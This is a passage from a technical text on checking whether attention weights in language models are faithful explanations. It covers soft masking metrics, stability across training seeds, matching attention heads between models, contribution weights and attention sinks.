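A comparison of rankings is fair only if the test removes the same amount of text for each. This is easy when the test removes a fixed share of tokens, but some newer tests use the scores themselves to decide how much to remove. In the soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, each token's score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, serves as a probability. The sufficiency test keeps a token with that probability and otherwise sets its vector to zero, while the comprehensiveness test removes the token with that probability. These versions aim to test the whole distribution of scores instead of only their order.

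In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that this design favors methods that give high scores to everything, because they keep more words. On IMDB reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept an average of 80 words, attention kept 17, and a method called Value Zeroing kept 8. Random scores got a better soft sufficiency than attention (0.132 versus 0.052, where higher is better) because they left more text in the model's input.

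Their correction, published in January 2026, raises every score to a power α, chosen for each text and method so that the average probability of keeping a word equals a fixed target π. For "a dull film", the attention weights 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 would keep one word in three on average. To keep half, the correction sets α to about 0.565, which changes the probabilities to 0.26, 0.80 and 0.45 but preserves their order. The test repeats this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and reports the area under the resulting curve.

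Huang and Chan applied the corrected measures to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets, using the last layer's attention weights. On sufficiency, attention averaged 0.49 for one model and 0.46 for the other. These averages were well above those of random scores (0.43 and 0.37) and close to those of gradient times input (0.50 and 0.47). On comprehensiveness, attention was no better than random for one model (0.77 against 0.78) and barely better for the other (0.51 against 0.50).

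The 0.77 is misleading, however, because BoolQ dominates the average. The measure divides by the change that a text of all zeros produces, so it can exceed 1. For that model, the BoolQ scores ranged from about 1.6 to 2.4, while nearly all the others were below 0.8. Without BoolQ, attention would average 0.57 and random scores 0.50, and attention would be nearly tied with the best of the nine methods. A validator should report these scores for each dataset before averaging them.

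Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness for both models. They used the same measures to choose how many layers it combines for each dataset and model, so part of its lead may come from that choice.

They also distinguish two ways to run the model on the altered text. The model can recompute its attention weights, or it can reuse those from the original text, so that only the content of the removed words changes. As with gradients, recomputing the weights suits a test of whether the prediction depended on a word, while reusing them isolates what each word contributed under the original weights.

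Equalizing the number of words doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar text. The soft measures set vectors to zero, which was one of the more disruptive replacements in Hase and colleagues' comparison. They also don't establish how attention compares with gradients. When Huang and Chan removed tokens outright in steps of 5% and counted label changes, attention did better than gradient times input on average, scoring 0.276 against 0.265 for Llama and 0.302 against 0.260 for Mistral. It did better on both sets of film reviews and worse on BoolQ for both models.

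## Repeating the explanation across training seeds

A masking test can show that one trained model relied on the words its attention map highlights, but not that another model trained the same way would rely on them too. To check, a validator trains the model several more times, changing only the random seed, and compares the attention maps for the same texts. The result matters most for claims about a task, such as the claim that certain phrases in hospital notes predict a diagnosis.

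### The procedure

The validator:

1. trains five to ten models with the same architecture, data and settings but different seeds;
2. checks that the models are about equally accurate, and keeps the test texts on which they all predict the same label;
3. records every model's attention weights on those texts;
4. computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the maps of each pair of models, and the overlap of their highest-ranked tokens;
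5. compares the trained models' maps with those of an untrained copy, to see how much overlap arises without any learning.

The seed normally sets the initial parameters, the order of the training examples, and which neurons dropout randomly switches off at each training step. It is safer to seed these separately. *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) compared transformers with 10 and 32 heads seed by seed, but at first the same seed gave the two models different batch orders, because initializing them used different numbers of random draws before the program shuffled the data. Giving the data loader its own seed solved the problem. It also lets a validator keep the data order fixed and vary only the starting parameters.

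A new seed often changes much less when a pretrained transformer is fine-tuned than when a model is trained from scratch. Every fine-tuning run starts from the same encoder, so only the newly added classification layers get new starting values. Ten fine-tuned copies of BERT may have similar attention maps because they started with the same attention heads, so their similarity is weak evidence that ten BERTs trained from scratch would have similar maps.

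Equal accuracy is not enough for step 2, because two models that are both 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of texts, and their maps may differ on those texts because their predictions do. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of a model for each task, selected a subset whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and used only texts on which all the selected models agreed. This filter removes the harder texts, so the maps are probably more stable on the rest than on the whole test set.

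Ten models give 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each model appears in nine of them. One unusual model therefore affects a fifth of the comparisons, so the validator should base the margin of error on the number of models. Some studies instead compare every model with a single base model, which makes the result depend on whether that model is typical.

### Measuring the overlap of top tokens

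Suppose two models rank the words of a 20-token review, and their top-five lists share three tokens. Together the lists contain seven distinct tokens. The Jaccard similarity is the number of shared tokens divided by this total, 3/7 or 0.43. In general, two lists of *k* tokens that share *s* have a similarity of s/(2k − s). The Jaccard distance is one minus the similarity, or 57% here, but only 40% of each list (two of five tokens) is missing from the other. A validator who reports a percentage difference therefore has to say which measure it refers to.

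Two random lists of *k* tokens from a text of *n* tokens share k²/n tokens on average, here 25/20 = 1.25. The probability that they share exactly *s* is

C(k, s) · C(n − k, k − s) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For five tokens out of 20:

| Shared tokens | Jaccard distance | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 19% |
| 1 | 89% | 44% |
| 2 | 75% | 29% |
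| 3 | 57% | 7% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0% | less than 0.01% |

The average distance expected by chance is 85%. Three shared tokens in one text are weak evidence that two models attend alike, but an average of three over several hundred texts would be strong.

Many studies compare the top 20% or 25% of tokens instead of a fixed number. In long texts, the similarity expected by chance is then about 0.11 for the top 20% and 0.14 for the top 25%. A percentage also changes what the test measures, because the top 20% is about four tokens in an average SST sentence but about 370 in an average Diabetes note, far more than anyone would look at on a heatmap.

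The JSD and the overlap of top tokens can lead to different conclusions, so a validator should report both. If two models both spread their attention almost evenly over a text, the JSD is close to 0, but tiny differences determine which tokens rank highest, and the two lists of top tokens may overlap no more than random lists would.

### How much overlap arises without training

Two models can rank tokens alike for reasons unrelated to the task, so their agreement can easily exceed that of random lists. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, measured agreement between models for gradient attribution and SHAP. They fine-tuned four transformers on each of four datasets, then trained each model again with new starting values for the layers above the pretrained encoder. For comparison, they made an "untrained" version by resetting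 those layers of the fine-tuned model to random values. The table gives the Jaccard similarity of the top 25% of tokens, averaged over all 16 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

For the plain gradient, the similarity between two training seeds was 0.68, but the trained model agreed just as well with a model whose upper layers were random. The overlap must therefore come largely from the text and the shared encoder. SHAP was the only method for which the two trained models agreed with each other much more than a trained model agreed with the partly random one.

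*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) applied the same two tests to scaled attention, a score based on attention weights. Across four seeds, the average similarity was 0.36 between trained models and 0.20 between trained and untrained ones, compared with about 0.14 by chance. When the models were trained with the paper's method to give more robust explanations, the similarity between seeds rose to 0.49 while the similarity to an untrained model stayed at 0.20, so the additional agreement came from training.

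### Attention across ten seeds

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, ran the most detailed seed study of attention, using the same kind of models and mostly the same datasets as Jain and Wallace. For each dataset, they trained ten LSTM classifiers and ten convolutional ones, all with an attention layer. Accuracy was fairly stable, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points across seeds. Attention was unstable, and on average 40 to 60% of the most important units differed between seeds. In one example, two convolutional models classified a review correctly and with high confidence while attending to completely different words.

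Madhyastha and Jain used Jaccard distance to compare the top 20% of tokens from each model. If the range of 40 to 60% refers to that distance, two models still shared between 57% and 75% of their top tokens. Random lists would have a distance of about 89%. The maps were therefore too unstable to support a general claim about which words matter, but they agreed much more than they would by chance.

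Madhyastha and Jain also measured the relative entropy (Kullback-Leibler divergence) between attention maps. It was low on SST and very high on Diabetes. Text length may account for part of this difference, because relative entropy, unlike the JSD, has no fixed maximum. The relative entropy between a map with all its weight on one token and a map with equal weights is 2.9 for a text of 19 tokens and 7.5 for one of 1,858.

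Gradient scores and LIME explanations varied much as attention did, which suggests that the models had learned to rely on different words. If only attention had varied, the attention layer would have been the more likely cause. LIME is less informative here because its random sampling can produce different explanations for the same model. A validator who includes it should first run it several times on one model and subtract that variation from the difference between seeds.

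### Seed variation as a yardstick for adversarial maps

Wiegreffe and Pinter used seed variation as the baseline for their adversarial attention maps. They trained eight LSTM models with different seeds and, for each text, plotted the largest JSD from the base model. Attention on SST was surprisingly stable. On Diabetes, attention for patients without the diagnosis varied so much across seeds that Wiegreffe and Pinter found the very different adversarial maps for this class less impressive.

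Their results give a rough idea of the scale. Models trained only to copy the base model's predictions, with no objective for attention, had an average JSD from the base model of 0.04 on IMDB, 0.06 on Anemia, 0.08 on SST and 0.10 on Diabetes. The best adversaries reached 0.41 to 0.51. Ordinary retraining may give higher figures than the first set, because copying a model's predictions can also lead to similar attention.

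The seed results for Diabetes weaken the argument against attention that relies on adversarial maps, because an adversarial map adds little evidence if ordinary retraining already produces very different maps. But they support another argument against attention, which is that the task does not determine where a model attends.

Stability across seeds is also limited as evidence. Attention on SST was stable across seeds, yet Wiegreffe and Pinter could increase the JSD on that dataset almost without limit without harming the predictions. Standard training on SST tends to produce similar attention maps, but a model can do the task just as well with a very different one.

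Explanations for the negative Diabetes class may be unstable because no particular word in a hospital note shows that a patient does not have diabetes. Loncour and colleagues reproduced this situation with artificial ten-word sentences. In the first version, every sentence in one class contained "John" and every sentence in the other contained "James", and explanations were almost identical across seeds. When a random word replaced "James", the models still reached perfect accuracy, but explanations for that class became much less stable.

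They measured this by correlating each model's explanation with the mean explanation of all the others. For the class without a marker word, the correlation was about 0.7. Because averaging removes noise, the correlation between two individual models' explanations would be lower, about 0.5 if all pairs were equally similar. The explanations came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network. The problem also applies to attention, since no map can highlight a word that is absent. A validator should therefore report seed stability separately for each class.

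### Training models to be more stable

To reduce the variation, Madhyastha and Jain updated a running average of the model's parameters after every batch and replaced the parameters with that average at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data). A second version updated the average only after larger-than-usual steps. In one of their comparisons, both versions lowered the relative entropy between attention maps by about 60%. The top tokens also overlapped more, so the maps had not simply become flatter.

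Their headline figure of 72% is instead the average reduction in the standard deviation of accuracy. There was little loss of accuracy, although on Diabetes the convolutional models fell from 87.4% to 85.9%. They repeated the attention experiments with 100 seeds on three datasets and found similar patterns. The method is useful for someone who is about to train a model and wants reproducible maps, but it cannot make the map of a model that is already trained more reliable.

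Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, instead trained a replacement for the attention weights. The new weights have to meet three conditions:

- the prediction stays close to the one with the original weights;
- the top *k* tokens largely match those of the original weights;
- small changes to the new weights barely change the prediction.

The training loss combines all three. In plots for a recurrent network, the new weights varied less across seeds than ordinary attention on several datasets. The paper also reports near-zero JSDs, but these measure how much the weights change when the input vectors are perturbed with noise or words are replaced with synonyms, not when the seed changes. A map that gave every token equal weight would score just as well.

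The second condition limits how much Hu and colleagues' method can help. If two models' original maps share only three of their top five tokens, replacement maps that keep each model's top five will also share only three. The third condition is more troubling for faithfulness because it favors models that are insensitive to the weights, a property Jain and Wallace counted against attention. A validator should run the weight-shuffling and masking tests on such a model before treating its stable map as an explanation.

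### Matching heads between transformers

In a model with a single attention layer, each token has one weight per seed, so the weights can be compared directly. The order of heads within a transformer layer is arbitrary, because swapping two heads, along with the parameters applied to their outputs, does not change the model's predictions. Head 3 in one model therefore has no particular relation to head 3 in another, and comparing them would make models look unstable even if they differed only in the order of their heads.

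One way around this is to compare a score that does not depend on the order. *Representative Attention For Vision Transformers* (2026) combined all heads of an image model into one map per query, then compared two seeds on 1,000 photographs. The most attended regions were similar but not identical. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compared final token scores across ten separately pretrained BERT models. Its own method, which tracks how the layers mix tokens, gave more consistent scores than gradient methods did. Such comparisons suit a validator who plans to show users a combined map, but they cannot show whether a particular head exists in every model.

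For that, the heads have to be matched. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, used a procedure with four steps:

1. Take a head in one model and a candidate from the same layer of another, run both models on the same prompt, and compute the cosine similarity of the two attention matrices, treating each as one long list of numbers.
2. Average the similarity over 100 prompts.
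3. Repeat this for every head in that layer of the other model and keep the highest average.
4. Average these best matches over all the other models.

For head *h*, this gives

S(h) = 1/(N − 1) · Σₙ maxⱼ [mean over prompts of cos(A_h, A_j)],

where *N* is the number of models, *n* runs over the other models, *j* runs over the heads in the same layer of model *n*, and A is a head's attention matrix.

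They applied it to 26 architectures for small generative models, with 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers. The smaller architectures had 50 training runs each, and the two 12-layer ones, which used the GPT-2 small design, had five each. In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the last layer. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Allowing a head to match one in any layer raised the scores only slightly, and most of the best matches were still at the same depth.

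AdamW, a common optimizer that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, produced much more stable heads than Adam in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without feed-forward layers. The models' ability to predict text hardly changed. Bali and colleagues link the difference in stability to the size of the query parameters, because layers with larger ones tended to be less stable. The correlation between size and stability was negative for all 18 architectures with at least four layers, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. The correlations of exactly −1 or 1 listed for the two-layer models are uninformative, because any two points lie on a line.

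Unstable heads might not matter if the model hardly used them, so Bali and colleagues switched off one head at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In later layers, switching off the less stable heads tended to hurt predictions more. This evidence is weak because the correlations within layers were small and noisy. With only eight heads per layer, two unrelated quantities would have a correlation beyond ±0.7 about 5% of the time.

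### Patterns that many heads share

A high score in this procedure does not necessarily mean that two heads have the same function. Suppose both heads give 80% of their weight to the first token, a common pattern in generative models, but one gives the remaining 20% to the subject of the sentence and the other gives it to the verb. The cosine similarity of their weights is 0.64/0.68, or 0.94, even though they differ completely on the words a reader would care about.

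Bali and colleagues also measured how similar each head was to the others in its layer of the same model. Heads in early and late layers were much alike, while those in the middle layers were the most distinct. Stability followed the same pattern, higher in the outer layers and lower in the middle. When all the heads in a layer resemble one another, a head will have a good match in another model whatever its role, so part of the high stability in the outer layers may reflect patterns their heads share. The middle layers may look less stable partly because their heads are more specialized.

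Taking the best match raises the scores further, especially when there are more candidates. As this would predict, the gap between the most and least stable layers was somewhat smaller in models with 16 heads per layer than in those with 8. Several heads can also match the same head in the other model, which can hide that one of them has no counterpart.

Prompt length also affects the score. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Some of this drop is arithmetic, because even unrelated heads look similar on short prompts. For example, suppose one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the first. In a generative model, the first position can attend only to itself, and the second position's previous token is the first token. The two attention matrices therefore agree in two rows, and their cosine similarity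 is 2/n, which is 0.40 for 5 tokens and 0.04 for 50.

A validator can correct for these effects by removing the first token's column, rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1, and subtracting the layer's average pattern before computing the similarity. As a control, the validator can also find each head's best match among the other heads of its own model. If the head's best match in a different model scores no higher, the score is not evidence that the head has a counterpart there.

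Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream, the vector that each layer adds to, was more stable across seeds than the heads were. That would help explain how models with different heads make similar predictions. But they measured the residual stream's stability with centered kernel alignment, which compares how two models arrange the same prompts relative to one another, so the scores are not on the same scale as those for the heads.

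### Finding heads by what they do

Researchers can also avoid matching whole matrices by defining a behavior in advance and finding the head that shows it most strongly in each model. Trott (2025) did this for heads that attend to the previous token in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. The study used nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models released for research. In every model, such heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, but their layer varied between seeds.

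The learning curves of same-sized models had an average correlation of 0.99, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. All the curves start low and rise at about the same time, and even models of different sizes had a correlation of 0.95. The timing of the rise is better evidence of consistency.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found a similar pattern for a more specific behavior. In "marinated lamb", the first word shows that "lamb" means food, and some heads attend strongly from "lamb" to "marinated". The strongest such head was in layer 3 in about half of the nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model and in layer 4 in the rest. It developed at nearly the same point in training in all nine. A researcher who studied only the main release would have placed it in layer 3.

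Researchers also have to define the behavior carefully. When Rivière and Trott inserted words to make phrases like "friendly sort of lamb", the strongest head in the main model attended mostly to "of", which showed that it had been tracking position rather than meaning. Stability across seeds would not have revealed this, since every seed could contain a head mislabeled in the same way.

### Two different maps can both be faithful

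If attention maps change with the training seed, a single map can't show which words matter for the task or for every model of that kind. Each map may still be faithful to its own model, since models trained with different seeds may rely on different words. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "a waste of time", one model may rely on the first description and another on the second. Zafar and colleagues suggest this kind of redundancy as one cause of unstable explanations.

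A validator can test this by masking each model's top words in both models. The figures below are invented. They are the drops in the probability of the predicted class.

| | Masking model A's top words | Masking model B's top words | Masking random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Here each model depends mainly on the words that its own map highlights, so both maps may be faithful and the models differ. If masking A's words had caused the larger drop in both models, the models would be relying on similar words and B's map would be misleading. If no drop had exceeded the one for random words, neither map would have identified words that the models depended on.

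A claim about the task may hold even when individual maps vary. For example, to test whether sentiment classifiers attend to adjectives, a validator can compute the share of attention on adjectives for each seed. That share could be stable even if the models put the most weight on different adjectives. Scoring larger units of text can also improve stability. *More Than Words* (2021) found that explanations that scored whole sentences were usually more stable across seeds than those that scored tokens, with exceptions for some models and datasets.

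### When only one trained model exists

A validator often cannot retrain a finished model, but can still test claims about that model alone by changing its weights and masking its input. These direct tests do not require training with other seeds. The validator should then conclude only that this model relied on certain words, not that those words predict the diagnosis.

If the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one and the training data are available, repeating the fine-tuning with a few different seeds is often feasible. This can reveal instability, but it measures only the variation from fine-tuning, so it cannot rule out further instability from the pretrained encoder.

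For claims about pretrained models, Trott recommends using model families released with several seeds or with saved stages of training, such as Pythia and OLMo 2. If a type of head appears in all nine Pythia seeds, it is more plausible that it would appear in a retrained version of another model. This is still an inference from one architecture and dataset to another, and it is weaker for much larger models. Saved stages of a single training run are a poor substitute for seeds because they share starting parameters and data order, so they usually resemble one another more than independently trained models do.

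## Correcting attention weights for value vectors and attention sinks

Masking and seed comparisons work with any per-token score, so a validator does not have to use raw attention weights. Each weight multiplies a value vector, whose length and direction also determine what the token adds to the layer's output.

Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and another a weight of 0.2, and their value vectors each have a single entry, −0.1 for the first and 2 for the second. The output is 0.8 · (−0.1) + 0.2 · 2 = 0.32. Dividing each term by the output gives contributions of −0.25 and 1.25. A heatmap of the attention weights would shade the first token darker, although it slightly lowers the output and the positive contribution comes entirely from the second.

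### Multiplying by the vector's length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed scoring token *j* for position *i* by

‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖ = αᵢⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖,

where f(xⱼ) is the token's value vector after the head's output matrix has converted it to the form that the layer adds up. In the one-dimensional case, the scores are 0.08 and 0.40. The order is now right, but the minus sign is lost.

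They tested the correction on BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the standard deviation of the vectors' lengths averaged 22% of their mean, so the correction is modest for most tokens. It matters most for the tokens with the largest weights. Earlier research had found that BERT attends heavily to its separator token, which marks the end of a passage, and that changing this attention barely affects its predictions. The separator's vectors tended to be short where its weights were large, with a Spearman's ρ of −0.69 between weight and length, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. BERT also reduces the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors. A word's rarity had a ρ of 0.75 with its vector's length but only 0.06 with its attention weight.

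The correction also improved word alignments taken from a German-to-English translation model. In the best layer, the error rate against reference alignments fell from 29.8% to 25.0%, averaged over five training seeds. This is stronger evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness, because a model may not translate using the alignment a person would draw.

To combine several heads, a validator should add their weighted vectors before measuring the length. If one head adds a vector and another subtracts nearly the same one, the token has little effect, but the sum of the two lengths would be large.

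### Adding the direction

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, added direction. If oᵢ is the output at position *i* and ṽⱼ is the converted value vector of token *j*, the contribution weight is

cᵢⱼ = ⟨oᵢ, αᵢⱼṽⱼ⟩ / ‖oᵢ‖² = αᵢⱼ · (‖ṽⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) · cos(oᵢ, ṽⱼ).

The three factors are the attention weight, the vector's length relative to the output's length, and the cosine of the angle between the vector and the output. Contribution weights sum to 1, like attention weights, but they can be negative or greater than 1. The table shows both corrections for the review "a dull film", where the output is (−1.66, 1.15), with length 2.02.

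| Token | Attention weight | Vector length | Weight × length | Cosine | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.09 | −0.82 | −0.04 |
| dull | 0.67 | 3.16 | 2.10 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| film | 0.24 | 2.24 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The vector that "film" adds is about a quarter as long as the output but nearly perpendicular to the output, so its contribution weight is close to 0. Removing "film" would still change the output's direction, so a small contribution weight doesn't prove that a token has a small effect.

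With several heads, oᵢ can be one head's output or the sum over all heads. The sum is usually better, because dividing by a single head's output makes every head look equally important, and the scores become very large when that output is close to zero. For example, weights of 0.5 on the values 1 and −0.9 give an output of 0.05 and contributions of 10 and −9.

### Testing the corrections by removing tokens

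Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared the scores in four generative models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. Their procedure was:

1. In each head, average a token's score over all the positions that can attend to it.
2. Set the value vectors of the highest-scored tokens to zero, layer by layer, so that later layers work with the altered vectors.
3. Measure the rise in perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the text.
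4. Repeat with the lowest-scored tokens, and for several shares of tokens removed.

These are versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, contribution weights did best and raw attention did worst for every model and every share removed. Multiplying attention by length improved the results, also dividing by the output's length improved them slightly further, and adding the cosine gave the largest improvement. The order was largely the same on ordinary web text. When low-scored tokens were also removed in LLaMA-3.1-8B during question-answering and language tasks such as MMLU, BoolQ and Winogrande, accuracy stayed at its original level up to a higher removal rate with contribution weights than with the other scores. The paper presents all these results as curves without exact values.

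In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the attention weight alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution weights for tokens after the first. The product of weight and length explained 58%, and the product of weight and cosine 83%. A heatmap of raw weights therefore misses more than half of the variation in what these tokens contribute to the layer.

The removal test somewhat favors contribution weights, as masking tests favor LIME, because it zeroes the same vectors that the score measures. It tests whether those vectors matter, not whether the words at those positions do. The comparison left out gradient scores, so it cannot show whether contribution weights are better than those. Because the test ranked tokens by the absolute value of the contribution weight, it supports using direction to judge the size of an effect but does not test the sign.

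Two design choices also affected the results. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens across all layers together instead of within each layer, contribution weights led by less, and the curves for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B became erratic. In the main test, they never removed attention sinks.

### Recognizing attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many positions while adding little content. In generative models it is usually the first token, whatever that token is. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads. BERT's separator token and patches of plain background in image models play a similar role.

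In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token received 71% of the attention on average but accounted for only 14% of the contribution, according to Cunningham and Muça Cirone. In the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the figures were 63% and 24%. The score based on length alone gave the first token 15% in that model, so adding direction raised its share. The paper, however, says that adding direction lowered the share in all models. It lists identical figures for the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models, so one row may be a copying error.

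*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) traces the first token's large attention weights to the angle between its key and the queries of later tokens. They point in nearly the same direction, which makes the attention scores high even though the key's unusually short length should lower them. The first token's value vector is also short.

To find sinks, a validator can average the attention each token receives over the positions that can attend to it, separately for each head. In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) selected heads where this average exceeded 0.75 for the first token. The survey describes a rule that classifies a token as a sink if its total attention exceeds a set multiple of the mean over all tokens, with multiples as high as 1,000. No token in a text of *n* tokens can receive more than *n* times the mean,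 so short texts need a much lower threshold. Some models have several sinks, and Cunningham and Muça Cirone found the additional ones by looking for tokens with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the start-of-text token.

A head may attend to an informative word from every position, so high attention alone does not show that a token is a sink. The validator should also check whether the token's value vectors are short and whether the token receives as much attention in unrelated texts.

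### How sinks distort heatmaps and masking tests

An attention sink makes every other token on the heatmap look pale and makes attention seem more selective than it is. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the average entropy of the weights was 1.21, which is roughly what equal weights on three tokens would give. Without the first token, it was 2.61, equivalent to equal weights on about 14 tokens.

The usual remedy is to drop the sink's column and rescale the other weights to sum to 1, but this hides how active the head was. Suppose one head gives 0.98 to the sink, 0.015 to "dull" and 0.005 to "film", while another gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. After rescaling, both heads have weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Fu and colleagues show that when the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is

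(1 − α_sink) · Σ α̃ⱼvⱼ,

where α̃ⱼ are the rescaled weights and the sum leaves out the sink. The factor in front is 0.02 for one head and 0.8 for the other. A validator who averages rescaled maps over heads should weight each map by this factor, or nearly inactive heads will count as much as active ones.

Some newer models have this factor built in. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, adds a learned number to the softmax denominator, so the weights on real tokens sum to less than 1. Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. The gate does not appear in the attention weights, so a heatmap for such a model should include it.

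Sinks cause a different problem in masking tests. A ranking by raw attention usually puts the sink first, so the test begins by removing it. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone allowed sinks to be removed, the models collapsed immediately if tokens were removed in order of attention, while perplexity rose much more smoothly if they were removed in order of contribution weight. The collapse is an excellent comprehensiveness score for attention, but Cunningham and Muça Cirone interpret it as evidence that attention weights rank structural tokens as if they were important.

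That interpretation is right for determining which words carried the content, but not which vectors the model needed. Excluding sinks therefore partly determines the conclusion, and a validator should report results with and without them. Contribution weights can also underrate sinks. Qwen3-8B relies on several sinks, but most of the scores ranked them low, so perplexity rose early when the test removed low-scoring tokens.

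The result also depends on how the sink is removed. Zeroing its value vector leaves the other attention weights unchanged. Blocking attention is otherwise one of the best ways to mask a token, but blocking attention to a sink makes the softmax distribute the whole weight among the remaining tokens. In the head that gave the sink 0.98, their weights would grow fifty-fold. A head that had added almost nothing would then add a great deal, and the resulting loss of accuracy would give no information about the content of the masked token.

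A model may also replace a missing sink. Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, masked the strongest sink in the image model CLIP, and another patch replaced it. When they masked that patch too, a third replaced it, and the order of replacement was roughly fixed. If a language model behaves the same way, masking its sink could have little effect even if the model depends on having one.

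### Whether sinks are passive or active

Researchers disagree about what sinks do. On the passive account, a head often has nothing useful to add, but the softmax forces its weights to sum to 1, so the model learns to put the excess weight on a token with a value vector near zero. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks help the model by keeping it from mixing too much information between positions.

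Fu and colleagues tested the passive account by setting the first token's value vector to zero. The table gives scores in percent, and the averages cover nine benchmarks.

| Heads where they zeroed the vector | Qwen3-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, MMLU | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-14B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4 | 75.4 | 87.6 | 66.9 |
| Heads with over 0.75 on the sink | 70.4 | 75.5 | 87.9 | 67.1 |
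| All heads | 64.1 | 50.3 | 87.6 | 65.9 |

Zeroing the first token's value vector made no difference in heads with a strong sink, as the passive account predicts. Zeroing it in all heads lowered the MMLU score by 25 points, which is a substantial loss, although Fu and colleagues call it negligible. Some heads that attend less to the first token evidently use the information in that vector.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks actively suppress information. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the average cosine similarity between the first token's value vectors and those of other tokens was about −0.2, while the other tokens' value vectors averaged about +0.2 with one another. Many small weights on similar vectors would push the output in their shared direction, and the sink's opposing vector would partly cancel that push. When they shrank the sink's vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30, perplexity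 rose steadily.

Shrinking the vector removes all of its content, so this experiment shows that the vector has an effect, but not that the effect comes from its opposing direction. Rotating the vector to be perpendicular to the others, without changing its length, would test this better. The experiment also covered all heads in those layers, so the rise in perplexity may come from the kind of heads that caused the loss in Fu and colleagues' table.

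Their other argument concerns the length of a head's output, which they approximate as

‖o‖ ≈ √(α²‖v₁‖² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)²κ²).

Here α is the weight on the sink, v₁ is its value vector, κ is the length of the weighted average of the other value vectors, and γ is the dot product of that average with v₁. They found that the output was shortest at a sink weight well below 1 and attribute this to the opposing directions, but the formula gives the same pattern without opposition. If v₁ has a length of 0.5, κ is 1 and v₁ is perpendicular to the average (γ = 0), the output has a length of 0.5 at α = 1 and a minimum length of 0.45 at α = 0.8. If the cosine between them is −0.2 instead, the minimum falls to 0.41 and moves to α = 0.76.

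Each account may be true of different heads. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in the same pretrained image models. Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of other tokens. Zeroing these vectors changed little, while replacing them with ordinary ones disrupted the model. Other sinks had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector at every position. Zeroing these value vectors changed the model's internal vectors substantially, but substituting the sink's vector from another image changed them much less. Even a sink that affects the model's internal vectors may therefore carry little information about the particular input.

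Architectural changes do not necessarily remove the problem. When Fesser and colleagues trained an image model with gates, sinks with near-zero vectors disappeared, but sinks of the other kind increased from 0.09 to 3.80 per image.

On either account, dark shading over the first token is not evidence that the prediction depended on it. But a validator should check a sink's value vectors in that head before assuming the sink has no effect. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that only some sinks have value vectors large enough to influence the output much.

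### Testing the sign of an effect

Lengths, like attention weights, are never negative, so correcting for length does not show whether a token counted for or against the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, devised a check with three steps:

1. Find the token with the largest score in absolute value.
2. Remove it and compute ΔC, the probability of the predicted class before removal minus the probability after.
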